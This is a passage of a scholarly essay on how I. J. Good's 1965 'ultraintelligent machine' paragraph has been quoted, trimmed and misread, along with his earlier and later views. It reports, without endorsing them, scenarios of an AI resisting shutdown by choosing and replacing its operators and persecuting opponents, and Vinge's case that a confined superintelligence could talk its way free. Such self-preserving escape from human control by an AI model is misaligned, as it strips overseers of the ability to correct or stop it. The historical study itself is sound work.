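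Chalmers also quotes the clause about the last invention, however, and stops before the condition about docility. His argument didn't need that sentence. Good had finished describing the explosion in the sentence before, and Chalmers could have ended the quotation there, though he would still have left out the bracketed references. He would have lost a memorable line, but the quotation wouldn't have misled anyone.

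Chalmers could also point out that he takes control very seriously. If a powerful machine has the wrong values, he writes, "we can expect disaster". He considers building an AI with no goals of its own, which would only answer questions or carry out set tasks, and thinks this might be a useful first step but unstable in the long run. He also considers giving machines suitable values, including human survival and obedience to human commands. He notes that if a machine learns instead of being programmed directly, its designers can influence its values only indirectly, for instance by rewarding some kinds of action. Good expected his machine to learn by reward and punishment, so this point suggests where its docility might come from, which the 1965 paper does not explain. Chalmers also proposes a slower explosion, in which the first machines place a strong negative value on creating successors,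 so that people have time to study each generation before allowing the next.

Chalmers clearly considers control in those pages, but a reader could well think that Good had forgotten about it. When Chalmers turns to the values of machines, he refers readers in a footnote to a long web document by the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and to works published between 2004 and 2009, but not to Good. Another sixteen words of the quotation on his first page would have given readers a precedent from 1965.

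MIRI and Awret can use the same defence, with the same weakness. Awret goes on to summarize proposals for confining such machines to a virtual world and for an "AI Nanny" to delay the explosion until people understand it better. The defence helps Kurzweil and Aschenbrenner less, because they use the quotation as an epigraph, which stands apart from the argument, and a reader has little reason to connect it with a warning somewhere in the text. The defence doesn't apply to the few lines on History of Information.

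The best argument for cutting the condition is that Good himself repeated the last-invention claim without it in his Conclusions, so it may seem fussy to insist that everyone else keep it. Chalmers seems to have known of the forecast in the Conclusions, since he gives 2000 as Good's date for the machine.

But readers of the Conclusions, unlike readers of a block quotation, have had the chance to read page 33. Good's omission suggests that he didn't think the condition had to accompany the claim every time. It doesn't show how much the condition mattered to him, and the 1959 lecture is better evidence on this than the Conclusions are.

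On page 17, Good (1959) asked people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and gave utopia and extermination as the possible outcomes.

The stakes are far higher here than in the famous paragraph. In 1965 Good says what people gain from a docile machine and leaves the alternative to the reader, who might suppose that the worst an undocile one could do is leave people with inventing still to be done. In 1959 the alternative is extermination. The lecture also offers a way round the difficulty about asking the machine. If its designers have already given it the aim of serving people, it has a reason to tell them how to control it, and a reason to tell the truth. (Good doesn't explain how to give a machine an aim, or how anyone would know that they had succeeded.)

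He expected very good machines to arrive in a rush, so he went on to recommend work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers as especially important "because it will lengthen the transition period" and so give people a chance to adapt. Chalmers also wanted more time, but Good, unlike him, doesn't ask anyone to hold the machines back.

Good could have changed his mind in the several years between the lecture and the paper, but the docility condition on page 33 is good evidence that he still thought some requirement on the machine's conduct was necessary. That makes it hard to treat page 78 as his considered view.

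*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists Good's lecture under 1959 for both the intelligence explosion and the need to give superintelligent machines human-friendly goals. Pablo Stafforini's website quotes the passage from the lecture with both outcomes and the aim of serving people intact. It marks one cut with a bracketed ellipsis in the first sentence, where Good had given the price of the machine.

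## Quotations that leave out the sentence about human survival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good's famous paragraph with the docility condition but without the survival sentence. In the text on the e-book site Bookmate, the quotation begins with Good's definition and ends at "under control". A reader who knows Good only from Bostrom will learn that he thought about control, but not that he wanted people to build the machine soon.

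Bostrom calls the passage "oft-quoted" and says Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of "this scenario". The survival sentence gives a reason for wanting the machine, which falls outside the scenario, and Bostrom needed a description of what would happen once somebody had built one. Earlier in the chapter, in an extract on the website of the bookseller Humanitas, he describes how economic growth has sped up. Humanity took about a million years in early prehistory to become productive enough to support another million people, two centuries by 5000 BC, and ninety minutes now. Good's paragraph fits this discussion because it describes how the pace might jump again.

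Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, and Koch, in Scientific American, also begin at the definition and keep the docility condition. Koch introduces the quotation by saying that governments and companies will compete to design smarter machines. The famous paragraph doesn't mention competition, so a reader could easily mistake that idea for part of Good's 1965 argument. Good did come to think that competition mattered a great deal, but the evidence is a note he wrote in 1998.

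The effect of the omission depends on the quotation's context. In a book about danger, a paragraph that ends with the problem of control reads as an early warning, and readers may conclude that Good wanted people to slow down. His advice in 1965 was to hurry. He thought humanity would not survive unless somebody built the machine early, so he considered delay dangerous too. Bostrom quotes Good accurately and doesn't claim otherwise, but the quotation can mislead when someone uses it as evidence of Good's attitude.

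The survival sentence has only thirteen words, so quoting it along with the famous paragraph takes little room. Nigel Toon, the head of Graphcore, a British company that designs AI chips, quotes both in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (2016), an article for the centenary of Good's birth. He gives the survival sentence as the opening line of Good's paper, then quotes the famous paragraph separately, through to the docility condition.

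But Toon uses the survival sentence to support his view that Good "fundamentally believed" such machines would benefit humanity, and Good doesn't say that there. Good said that people needed the machine, which leaves open whether it would treat them well. A patient may likewise need an operation that could kill him. Toon's readers can at least see the docility condition a few lines further down and question his reading.

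The quotation page at organism.earth includes the sentence about human survival but omits the condition that the machine be docile, which makes Good seem more hopeful than he does in any other version. As quoted there, he says that humanity's survival depends on building the machine and that people need never invent anything else afterward. The page also includes the forecast from his Conclusions that the machine will probably be built before 2001. None of its eight quotations mentions control or any harm the machine might do.

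The compiler seems to have trimmed Good's sentences so they could stand alone. Another of the quotations begins "The machine has the advantage in speed", with a capital letter, where Good's sentence begins "The reason for this effectiveness is that". The compiler may have cut the docility condition for the same reason, and probably wasn't trying to make Good sound cheerful.

Sorted by which of the two pieces they contain, the quotations look like this:

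| | Docility condition included | Docility condition missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival sentence included** | Toon; Barrat, once he has restored the ending | organism.earth; Roanoke College |
| **Survival sentence missing** | Bostrom; Vinge; Koch | Chalmers; Awret; Kurzweil; MIRI; History of Information; Aschenbrenner |

Three of the five writers who keep the condition leave out the survival sentence, and one of the two who include it, Barrat, was writing about the omission. Five writers are far too few to establish how common the omission is, but the count fits Barrat's impression that writers almost always leave the sentence out. Even writers who take care over the end of the paragraph can still omit it.

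### Clarke's essay and Muehlhauser's timeline

The survival claim reached a large audience in 1968, when the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke reported it in an essay for Playboy, *The Mind of the Machine*. Clarke says Good believes that the survival of "our civilization" may depend on building ultraintelligent machines. This is milder than what Good wrote. Good's sentence is about the survival of man, and people could survive the loss of their civilization. He also wrote "depends", not "may depend", and said the construction had to be early. Clarke adds a reason that is not in Good's sentence, that machines more intelligent than people could solve all their problems.

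Clarke then quotes Good as writing that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need make", without the docility condition. The beginning of his quotation matches page 33 of the paper, but the ending, which lacks "ever", matches page 78. He may have blended the two, or copied page 33 and dropped "ever". Good himself left out the condition on page 78, so Clarke may not have cut it.

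The essay doesn't make Good sound carefree, though. Earlier in it, Clarke quotes, without giving a source, another remark by Good, that building such a machine would be "playing with fire". Good adds that people have played with fire before and that it helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replies that this time people may be the "other animals". Together, the survival claim and the remark about fire gave Clarke's readers a better idea of Good's attitude than Bostrom's readers got from a much more accurate quotation.

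In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, Muehlhauser quotes Good's work from 1959, 1970 and 1982 but mentions the 1965 paper only in cross-references. He had a good reason, since the 1959 lecture already contained the intelligence explosion. Because the timeline is about danger, most of what he quotes from Good is too. In 1970, Good explained why people couldn't rely on switching an ultraintelligent machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. A reader of the timeline would be unlikely to guess that five years earlier Good had published a paper saying that human survival depended on building such a machine.

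Under 1988, Muehlhauser's timeline lists the idea that people may need to rush toward AI, even though it threatens their existence, because it could help them against other threats. He credits this idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Good had published the outline of it 23 years earlier. In the survival sentence he urged early construction of the machine for the sake of human survival, and then in the value paragraph he allowed that it might make the human race redundant. Moravec gave an argument where Good had mostly made assertions, but a history of the idea ought to include Good's earlier version.

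The timeline does include a near copy of the survival sentence, under 1974 and credited to Julius Lukasiewicz. His paper *The Ignorance Explosion* says that human survival "may depend on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and "render the human race redundant". Apart from "may", the first half is Good's sentence, and Good uses "redundant" in the value paragraph. Muehlhauser quotes the passage for a different point, that nobody can predict much about what such a machine would do, and doesn't connect it with Good. Clarke had also written "may depend", so perhaps both men were following a softer version that Good gave somewhere else. They could equally well have found "depends" too strong and changed it independently.

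### What the machine would be worth

Lukasiewicz puts the hope and the danger into one sentence. Good does much the same in the value paragraph, where he estimates what the machine would be worth. He starts from a writer called Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more, he says, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might do enormous harm instead of good. But because it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he thinks it might not be extravagant to value it at a *megakeynes*, a million times the value of Keynes.

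Good goes straight on to "the opposite possibility", that the human race will become redundant. He also asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete. The machines will create social problems, he says, but they might also solve them, along with the problems made by "microbes and men". He expects people to fear and respect the machines and perhaps even love them. All this seemed "very real and urgent" to him.

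The sums are easier to follow in pounds:

1 keynes = £100,000 million = £10¹¹

1 megakeynes = 10⁶ × £10¹¹ = £10¹⁷

1 millikeynes = 10⁻³ × £10¹¹ = £10⁸

Good thought backers were likely to put up at most a millikeynes, or £100 million. If success is worth a megakeynes, the project breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If the garbled "108" in Bradbury's transcription should be a chance of 10⁻⁸, backers could expect an average return of £1,000 million on their £100 million.

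The break-even chance had to be tiny, because £100 million would have bought far fewer artificial neurons than the brain has real ones. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, it was worth $280 million, enough for 28 million artificial neurons at the ten dollars Good allowed for each. He put the number of neurons in the human cerebral cortex at about five billion, roughly 180 times as many. He could argue for such a project without showing that it was likely to work, as long as the prize was so large that almost any chance of winning it was worth the money.

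A megakeynes is more than £30 million for each of the three billion or so people then alive. Whether that is extravagant depends on whether one also counts people not yet born, of whom there will be a great many if the human race survives indefinitely.

Good has just called the sign uncertain, but his calculation uses the positive sign throughout. Suppose a machine is worth plus one megakeynes if it turns out well and minus one if it turns out badly. If the chance of its turning out well is 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises from one in a billion to five in a billion, which is still tiny. But at 50% the average is zero, and no chance of success would justify spending anything. Below 50%, building the machine would do more harm than good on average. The size of the possible benefit therefore justifies the spending only for someone who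 already thinks the machine is more likely to help than to harm.

The survival sentence bears directly on this. Let *a* be humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely without the machine, *b* its chance with the machine, and *V* the worth of surviving. If survival is all that matters, the machine is worth (*b* − *a*)*V*. Good gives no figure for either chance, but a few invented ones show how much depends on *a*:

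| Chance of survival without the machine | Chance with it | Worth of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.6*V* |
| 50% | 60% | +0.1*V* |
| 90% | 60% | −0.3*V* |

The machine is equally dangerous in every row, but the rows differ in how well people would get on without it. Someone who has read only the famous paragraph will probably assume that they would get on well enough, as in the bottom row, so building a machine that people might fail to control looks like a terrible risk. Good's opening sentence, about survival, puts him in the top row. The main thing a reader misses without that sentence is that Good could take the danger seriously and still want the machine, because he thought the alternative was worse.

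Taken literally, though, the survival sentence is hard to reconcile with the value paragraph. If humanity has no chance without the machine, building it can't reduce that chance, and the sign of the machine's value shouldn't be uncertain. Good might have been thinking of other harms, such as a machine that ended the human race sooner or made people's lives miserable. More likely, he didn't believe the chance without the machine was exactly zero, and the paper's first sentence overstates his view. A writer who wants a single quotation to represent Good's opinion of the machine would do better to use the value paragraph, which mentions both survival and redundancy.

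### Why survival might depend on a machine

Good doesn't say what he thought threatened humanity's survival. According to Barrat, he saw people "beset by so many complex, looming problems", among them the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, that only better thinking could save them. Barrat connects this with Good's wartime work at Bletchley Park. Good had seen machines help to defeat a mortal threat there, so he might well have hoped that a cleverer machine could do it again. The statistician Golde Holtzman, a friend of Good's, told Barrat that the three things that stirred Good's feelings were the Second World War, the Holocaust and the British state's treatment of Turing.

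This is plausible, but it is an inference. In the value paragraph, Good mentions only the problems made by "microbes and men" and those the machines themselves would cause. "Men" could cover the arms race, but also much else. Barrat himself writes of a "link in my mind" between the war work and the paper, and says that no straight line connects the two.

Barrat also includes the assassination of President Kennedy in the period leading up to Good's idea, but it happened too late. Good finished his first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's death, and he describes the version of May 1964 as only slightly amended. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which Barrat mentions too, does fit, since it took place in October 1962, the same month as the first of the talks on which Good based the paper.

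Good's employment supports Barrat's explanation better than the news does. His curriculum vitae, posted by Virginia Tech (2004), shows that he worked for the British government for all but three of the years from 1941 to 1962, first on codes and later at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. He drafted the paper while he was a consultant at the Institute for Defense Analyses. This career gave him strong reasons to think about nuclear war. In 1998, Good described the survival sentence as his words "during the Cold War". He had already given the year of the paper, so he probably meant the phrase as more than a date. It is the closest Good himself came to an explanation, though it is short and he wrote it more than thirty years later.

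His 1970 proposals suggest the same. According to its abstract, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions a scheme for "press-button peace", which would use computers to help countries cooperate. So five years after the 1965 paper, he thought computers might help to prevent war. The abstract doesn't say that the scheme required an ultraintelligent machine.

Disease is another possibility, and the word "microbes" makes it hard to dismiss. In a 1962 chapter that Barrat quotes, Good expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease. He added that they could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, to compensate for the problems they had caused. Good evidently expected them to be useful well beyond the Cold War.

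Good might also have been thinking of the very long run, since he writes of a good chance of surviving "indefinitely". In the 1988 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand, and that a more capable culture has a better chance of coping. Such dangers would explain why survival needs a very clever machine at some point, but not why the machine has to come *early*, because the expansion of the sun leaves plenty of time. "Early" makes more sense if the danger was already present in the 1960s, which favours Barrat's answer.

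Good may also have simply wanted a striking first line. The paper is partly a plea for money, and he says in the introduction that many people will have to talk big before anyone gets the machine onto the drawing board. But he returns to survival when he works out what the machine is worth, which would be odd if the opening were only for effect. He probably exaggerated how much depended on the machine but otherwise meant what he wrote.

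### The note of 1998

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person and sent it in, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She then found a copy of the biography among Good's papers.

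In it Good quotes the survival sentence and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, "because of international competition", and he calls people lemmings, which in popular belief follow one another over cliffs. He also repeats his old joke that man will probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image. The joke sounds much less reassuring after the remark about lemmings than it did in 1965, when it ended the second paragraph of a paper that opened by saying people needed the machine in order to survive.

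Good still expected an intelligence explosion in which machines would surpass people, but he had changed his view of how that would turn out. Taken literally, his substitution ("The extinction of man depends on the early construction" of the machine) would mean that people are safe from extinction as long as nobody builds it. He can hardly have meant that, and presumably meant that the machine would cause extinction.

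He doesn't explain how international competition would do this, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A government that fears the machine may build it anyway because it fears a rival's machine more. If every government reasons this way, they will all build it, even though each would have preferred that nobody did. Others had made this argument long before Good's note. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who predicted in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand control to machines or be dominated by countries that had already done so.

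The note isn't evidence of what Good meant in 1965, because in it he says that his view has changed. He contrasts his words "during the Cold War" with what he "now suspects". International competition, the reason he gives for despair, doesn't appear in the famous paragraph or the value paragraph. A writer who says that Good predicted human extinction in 1965 is therefore attributing to him a view that he dated to 1998. Quoting the survival sentence as his settled view is also misleading, because it leaves out his later correction.

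Good's view changed less than Barrat suggests. Barrat calls the note a "U-turn" and says he had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil. But Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and redundancy in 1965. In the 1970 paper, as Muehlhauser quotes it, Good said the effects of the machine would be enormous, "good or bad", and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. By 1998 he had come to think the bad outcome likely, and he no longer believed that people could prevent the machines from taking over.

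Barrat might have been less surprised if he had given more weight to the value paragraph. In the io9 extract he quotes the end of it, starting from "The machines will create social problems". In the sentence just before that, Good says the human race may become redundant, and the remark about the uncertain sign comes one sentence earlier. These two sentences best show that Good was never simply an optimist, and Barrat leaves them out, although he complained, with good reason, that other writers left out two important ideas.

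Everyone who cites the note depends on Barrat's transcription, and he sometimes gets details wrong. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915, but the curriculum vitae from Virginia Tech lists 1916. He also places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, but the IEEE Computer Society's biography lists Hut 8. The biography's text dates from 1995, so it can't confirm the note. These slips are no reason to doubt that the note exists or that Barrat has its meaning right. Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the document, though she also supplied it.

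The note is itself now quoted incompletely. The Roanoke College course page quotes the words "'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" without "he now suspects", which makes Good's suspicion read as a recommendation. The page also credits Barrat, not Good, with the statement that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over. Good wrote about himself as "he", so his words can look like someone else's.

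## Joined quotations, missing references and the remark on science fiction

Vinge kept the docility condition when he quoted Good in 1993, but he joined it to a sentence that comes 45 pages later in the paper. After "under control" he put an ellipsis and then Good's forecast, from the Conclusions, that somebody will more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. This makes the two passages look adjacent in the original.

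An ellipsis doesn't show how much the writer has skipped, and most readers will guess a phrase or a sentence or two. Vinge's ellipsis replaces the science-fiction remark, the rest of Section 2 and six whole sections on communication, meaning, recall and the brain. It also replaces the opening of the Conclusions, where Good describes what follows as mainly his own opinion.

The join affects how people read the docility condition. In Vinge's block quotation, Good calls the machine the last necessary invention twice in a row, first on condition that it is docile and then, in the forecast, with no condition. A reader will naturally apply the condition to the forecast too and think Good was predicting a *docile* machine before 2001, which he probably never did. In the original, 45 pages on neurons and information theory separate the two statements, so a reader would be unlikely to connect them.

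Vinge may have wanted the forecast because he had just made one. A few paragraphs earlier he says he will be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrives before 2005 or after 2030. He names the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good finished his first draft in April 1963, almost exactly thirty years before Vinge gave his talk at the end of March 1993, so Good fits Platt's complaint, though Vinge doesn't connect the two.

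Vinge also shortens the forecast itself without marking the cut. He puts a full stop after "need make", where Good goes on to give the reason, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion. Readers lose little, since the first half of the block quotation already mentions the explosion.

### Three versions of Vinge's quotation

Vinge's essay circulates in several versions, and the quotation differs slightly in each. The longest text, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, repeats a word in "any any man" and puts underscores around "last", the usual way to show italics in plain text. The shorter *Technological Singularity* does neither. A 2013 anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted *Technological Singularity* with comments that Vinge had added in 2003. This version has a note in square brackets saying that Good cites three of his earlier papers.

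| | Longer version | Shorter version | 2013 reprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any man" | "any" appears twice | as Good wrote it | as Good wrote it |
| "Last" | stressed | not stressed | not stressed |
| Good's three references | missing, with no mark | missing, with no mark | ellipsis and a note in brackets |
| Join between pages 33 and 78 | ellipsis | ellipsis | ellipsis |
| Reason for the forecast | missing, with no mark | missing, with no mark | missing, with no mark |

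The repeated "any" is only a typing slip, but it could help to trace copies. A later quotation with "any any man" almost certainly comes from the longer version, though one without the slip could too, because most people would correct it as they copied.

The underscores around "last" may be Vinge's, since he uses them for emphasis elsewhere in the essay, or they may reproduce italics in Good's printed paper. Plain-text copies of the paper don't preserve italics, so checking this requires a scan. If the emphasis is Vinge's, he should have said so. Either way, it draws attention to the finality of the invention and away from the more modest word "need".

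### Vinge's complaint about Good

In all three versions, Vinge follows the quotation by granting that Good understood what matters most about the runaway, but complains that he does not "pursue its most disturbing consequences". He argues that a machine of the kind Good describes would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

If "pursue" means to follow up an idea at length, the complaint is fair. Vinge discusses the physical extinction of the human race, and then a future he thinks might be even more frightening. In it, greater minds keep human-level ones for narrow jobs, as people keep animals, and use some of them for "nothing more than digital signal processing". Good discusses nothing like this in Section 2 or the Conclusions.

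But a reader who has only Vinge's block quotation will conclude that Good had not noticed the consequences, and the passages replaced by the ellipsis contradict this. In the value paragraph, Good allows that the human race may become redundant. He also raises two questions that nobody asks about a tool, about machines in pain and about dismantling obsolete ones.

Vinge also ends the quotation at an unlucky point. He defines the Singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Good's next sentence, which Vinge leaves out, is "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." It is the closest Good comes to Vinge's thesis in the paper's Conclusions. The omitted sentence weakens the complaint, but it also supports it, because Good does not develop the thought.

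Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, also cut Good's remark that people seldom make "this point" outside science fiction. In the paragraph after his complaint, Vinge suggests that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect of the coming change, because they found they could no longer imagine the far future. Good's remark would have given him a statistician's support for taking such writers seriously, but he may not have thought it worth the space.

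In the longer version, Vinge returns to Good when he discusses Eric Drexler, an engineer who had written about the limits of technology. Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge calls this Good's machine "with a dose of caution", which implies that Good's own version had none, although Vinge had quoted the docility condition a page or two earlier. The phrase is understandable, because Good relied on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it, whereas Drexler wanted to confine it.

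Vinge's argument against Drexler works at least as well against Good. Imagine yourself locked up, he says, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, one year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters:

31,557,600 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 seconds.

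People confining a machine, as Drexler proposed, could at least try to ignore advice they had not asked for. Under Good's condition, people would ask the machine how to control it and then act on the answer. Vinge therefore had a strong objection to the docility condition, but he directed it at Drexler's proposal instead.

He also knew that Good had thought about how superior beings ought to behave. In the longer version he credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the rule wonderful but could not easily say what anyone would gain by following it. The corresponding passage in the shorter version has no mention of the rule, so readers of that version get the complaint about Good without the later credit. In the 2013 reprint, the rule is back as one of Vinge's comments, with the admission that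 he can't find the reference. (The longer version gives one.)

By 1998 Good and Vinge agreed more than Vinge's criticism suggests. Vinge had argued that governments could not stop such machines even if they were all in deadly fear of them, because any country that held back would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Good likewise gave international competition as the reason people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

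### The three references in brackets

Most people who quote the famous paragraph drop the three references from the end of the sentence about the intelligence explosion, and few mark the omission. This is understandable, because the numbers 22, 34 and 44 mean nothing without Good's reference list, and writers often leave such things out to make a quotation easier to read. But the references are the only sign in the paragraph that Good had written about the idea before, so without them he seems to have first thought of it in 1965.

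Reference 22 is Good's 1951 review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Pablo Stafforini's web page *recursive self-improvement* quotes Good's sentence from the review saying that a machine would probably cross the threshold between being a man's intellectual inferior and his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

In this sentence Good connects a machine's ability to work on itself with its overtaking people, which is part of the later argument, but he doesn't say there that the machine would build a successor or that one improvement would lead to another. He cited the review in 1965 beside the words "intelligence explosion", so by then he evidently regarded it as a step towards the idea.

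*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the 1959 IBM report listed as reference 34, describes a machine that designs a better machine, followed by an "explosion". Good already puts the word in quotation marks there. He gave the lecture behind the report on 17 December 1958, so he was describing the explosion to an audience more than four years before he finished the first draft of the 1965 paper.

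Someone who followed up this reference would also find a forecast to set beside the one on page 78. In the lecture, Good guesses that a really useful artificial brain will take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That gives a range of

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years to 20 × 1.5 = 30 years,

or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess applies only if somebody develops the brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. A useful artificial brain need not be ultraintelligent, so the two forecasts are not about quite the same thing. But he expected no artificial brain to be much use until it was near the size at which the explosion starts, so he can't have thought the gap between them was large. By 1965 he was giving the machine until the end of the century.

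Reference 44 is a chapter, "The social implications of artificial intelligence", from *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited with two colleagues. It is probably the source of the remark Barrat quotes about machines causing overpopulation by eliminating disease. The title alone shows that Good was thinking about the machines' effects on society as well as how to build them.

The missing references leave a gap in Vinge's history of the idea. He writes that in the 1950s "there were very few who saw it", and names only the mathematician John von Neumann. He admits that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not the superhuman minds that Vinge considers the essence of the Singularity. Good appears only under the 1960s, yet two of the three references that Vinge left out are from the 1950s, and in one of them Good describes the runaway that Vinge could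 not find in von Neumann. Good remains under the 1960s even in the 2013 reprint, which has a note that he cites three earlier papers.

The references at this point show that Good had described an intelligence explosion by the end of 1958. They don't show that he was the first to think of one, because he cites only himself. He introduces them with "for example", so he may also have written about it elsewhere.

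A reader who keeps the numbers can still end up with the wrong works. Good's list has an extra entry, 16a, which he or the publisher presumably added after numbering the rest. If someone counts the entries straight through, or a database does so automatically, every work after that point moves up by one. The three numbers then lead to these works:

| Number in the text | Work Good meant | Work with that number if 16a counts as 17 |
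|---|---|---|
| 22 | Review of Hartree's book (1951) | *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) |
| 34 | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) | "Could a machine make probability judgments?" (1959) |
| 44 | "The social implications of artificial intelligence" | "The mind-body problem, or could an android feel pain?" (1962) |

This mistake would be hard to notice because all three of the wrong works are by Good and two have titles about thinking machines. A reader would have to search them for a mention of the intelligence explosion before suspecting that the numbers were wrong.

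Bradbury's transcription keeps Good's numbering, including 16a, but has an error in the third entry. Good referred readers to "[41]" for the details of *The Scientist Speculates*, but the transcription has "1411", presumably because the software read the square brackets as ones.

### What "this point" means

Right after the docility condition, Good says it is curious that "this point" is made so seldom outside science fiction. He could mean the intelligence explosion, the claim about the last invention or the need for control. He might also mean the whole argument, which would be nearly the same as meaning the explosion.

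If Good meant the explosion, he was complaining that other people had missed a step in the reasoning and so undervalued the machine. If he meant control, he was warning readers in 1965 that they were neglecting a danger.

The next two paragraphs of the paper suggest that the point in Good's remark on science fiction is the explosion. Good first answers the story about the machine that refuses to design a better one, which is an objection to the explosion. He then turns to Bowden, who had spoken on television, and concludes that clever people can "overlook" the explosion. Bowden is thus an example of someone outside science fiction failing to make that point.

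The bracketed references fit this reading too. Good attaches them to the explosion as examples of discussion outside fiction. All three are to his own work, so it is unsurprising that he then calls such discussion rare. Readers can't see this connection when a quotation omits the references.

Reading "this" as the last-invention claim has some grammatical support, because the claim is the main clause of the sentence just before the remark, and "this" usually refers to what a writer has just asserted. But it makes little practical difference whether Good meant the claim or the explosion. He presents the claim as a consequence of the explosion, so anyone who overlooked the explosion would have missed the claim as well.

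The view that the remark refers to control has more support than it first seems to. The docility condition is the last thing Good mentions before the remark. Machines that turn on their makers are also a favourite subject of science fiction, so a complaint that only novelists discuss control would make sense. Good also repeats the phrase at the end of the value paragraph. After discussing redundancy, machines in pain, and social problems, he writes that these matters seem to him "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". He clearly thought that people outside fiction should pay more attention to the dangers, among other things.

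That sentence, however, refers to "these remarks", meaning the ones in the value paragraph, which include the hope that the machines will solve social problems and that people may even love them. It doesn't follow that Good meant the same thing by "this point" three paragraphs earlier. His discussion of the machine that refuses to do its work was an obvious place to say more about control, but he considers only whether the explosion could still go ahead. Judging from the surrounding text, by "this point" he most likely meant the explosion, or the argument that leads to it, though he never says so.

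Many readers take the remark as a warning all the same. One online encyclopedia's article on the danger to humanity from AI has introduced the whole paragraph by saying that Good thought people underappreciated the risks. The paragraph supports this only if "this point" refers to control. The end of the value paragraph would have been better evidence, though even there Good asks for emphasis on the good possibilities as well as the bad.

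A short text written to persuade policy makers and technology executives goes further. It quotes the paragraph in full, then says Good was concerned that people might lose control of the machine and recognized that this concern deserved attention although usually only science fiction dealt with it. A briefer version goes directly from the quotation to the statement that far more people now take "this concern" seriously. The only thing in the paragraph those words could refer to is the docility condition. The writer has read "this point" as "this concern" and expects the audience to do the same.

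The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, quotes the same five sentences for the opposite purpose. He calls the idea of evil, ultraintelligent machines an old fear that dates to the 1960s, and after the quotation he adds that the machines might not be docile at all and might enslave humanity. Then he urges readers to stop worrying about science-fiction scenarios and deal with AI's actual problems. In Floridi's essay, Good represents the people who are afraid, although what he wrote in that paragraph is a condition and not a fear. (Good's own mention of extermination, in the 1959 report, would have suited Floridi much better, and it is in one of the three references missing from his quotation.)

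In The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse*, the reporter Mark Hilliard quotes the last-invention clause, calls it "a chillingly simple surmise", and then resumes the quotation with the science-fiction remark. The docility condition is missing, and Hilliard's comment hides the omission by standing in its place. "This point" now seems to refer to the last invention, the only claim left in the quotation, and nothing in this version shows readers that it could refer to control.

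Hilliard probably did not take the words from Good's paper. He says that another essay by Floridi opens with Good's views, and he writes "ultra-intelligent" with a hyphen. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi spells the word without a hyphen in Good's first two sentences but with one in the third, which Hilliard quotes. Bradbury's transcription has no hyphen there. A newspaper might add one as house style, so the hyphen is only weak evidence that Hilliard copied Floridi. But if Floridi used the same quotation in both essays, the quotation Hilliard saw included the docility condition, and he removed it.

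In the Irish Times, Hilliard also reports that, in Good's account, "Mankind becomes redundant" after the explosion, but Good mentioned this only as a possibility. The encyclopedia cites Hilliard's article for the statement that Good thought the risks were underappreciated, but Hilliard does not say that either.

### Quotations that start partway through

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes Good in *Quotes*, its page of statements by well-known people. The quotation begins "An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", with a capital letter and no ellipsis, but in Good's paper these words come partway through his second sentence. The quotation omits his definition and the clause that gives his reason, that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which the machine surpasses everyone.

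PauseAI's quotation keeps the docility condition and ends where Good's sentence ends, before the science-fiction remark. Chalmers, by contrast, quoted the argument in full in 2010 but cut the condition.

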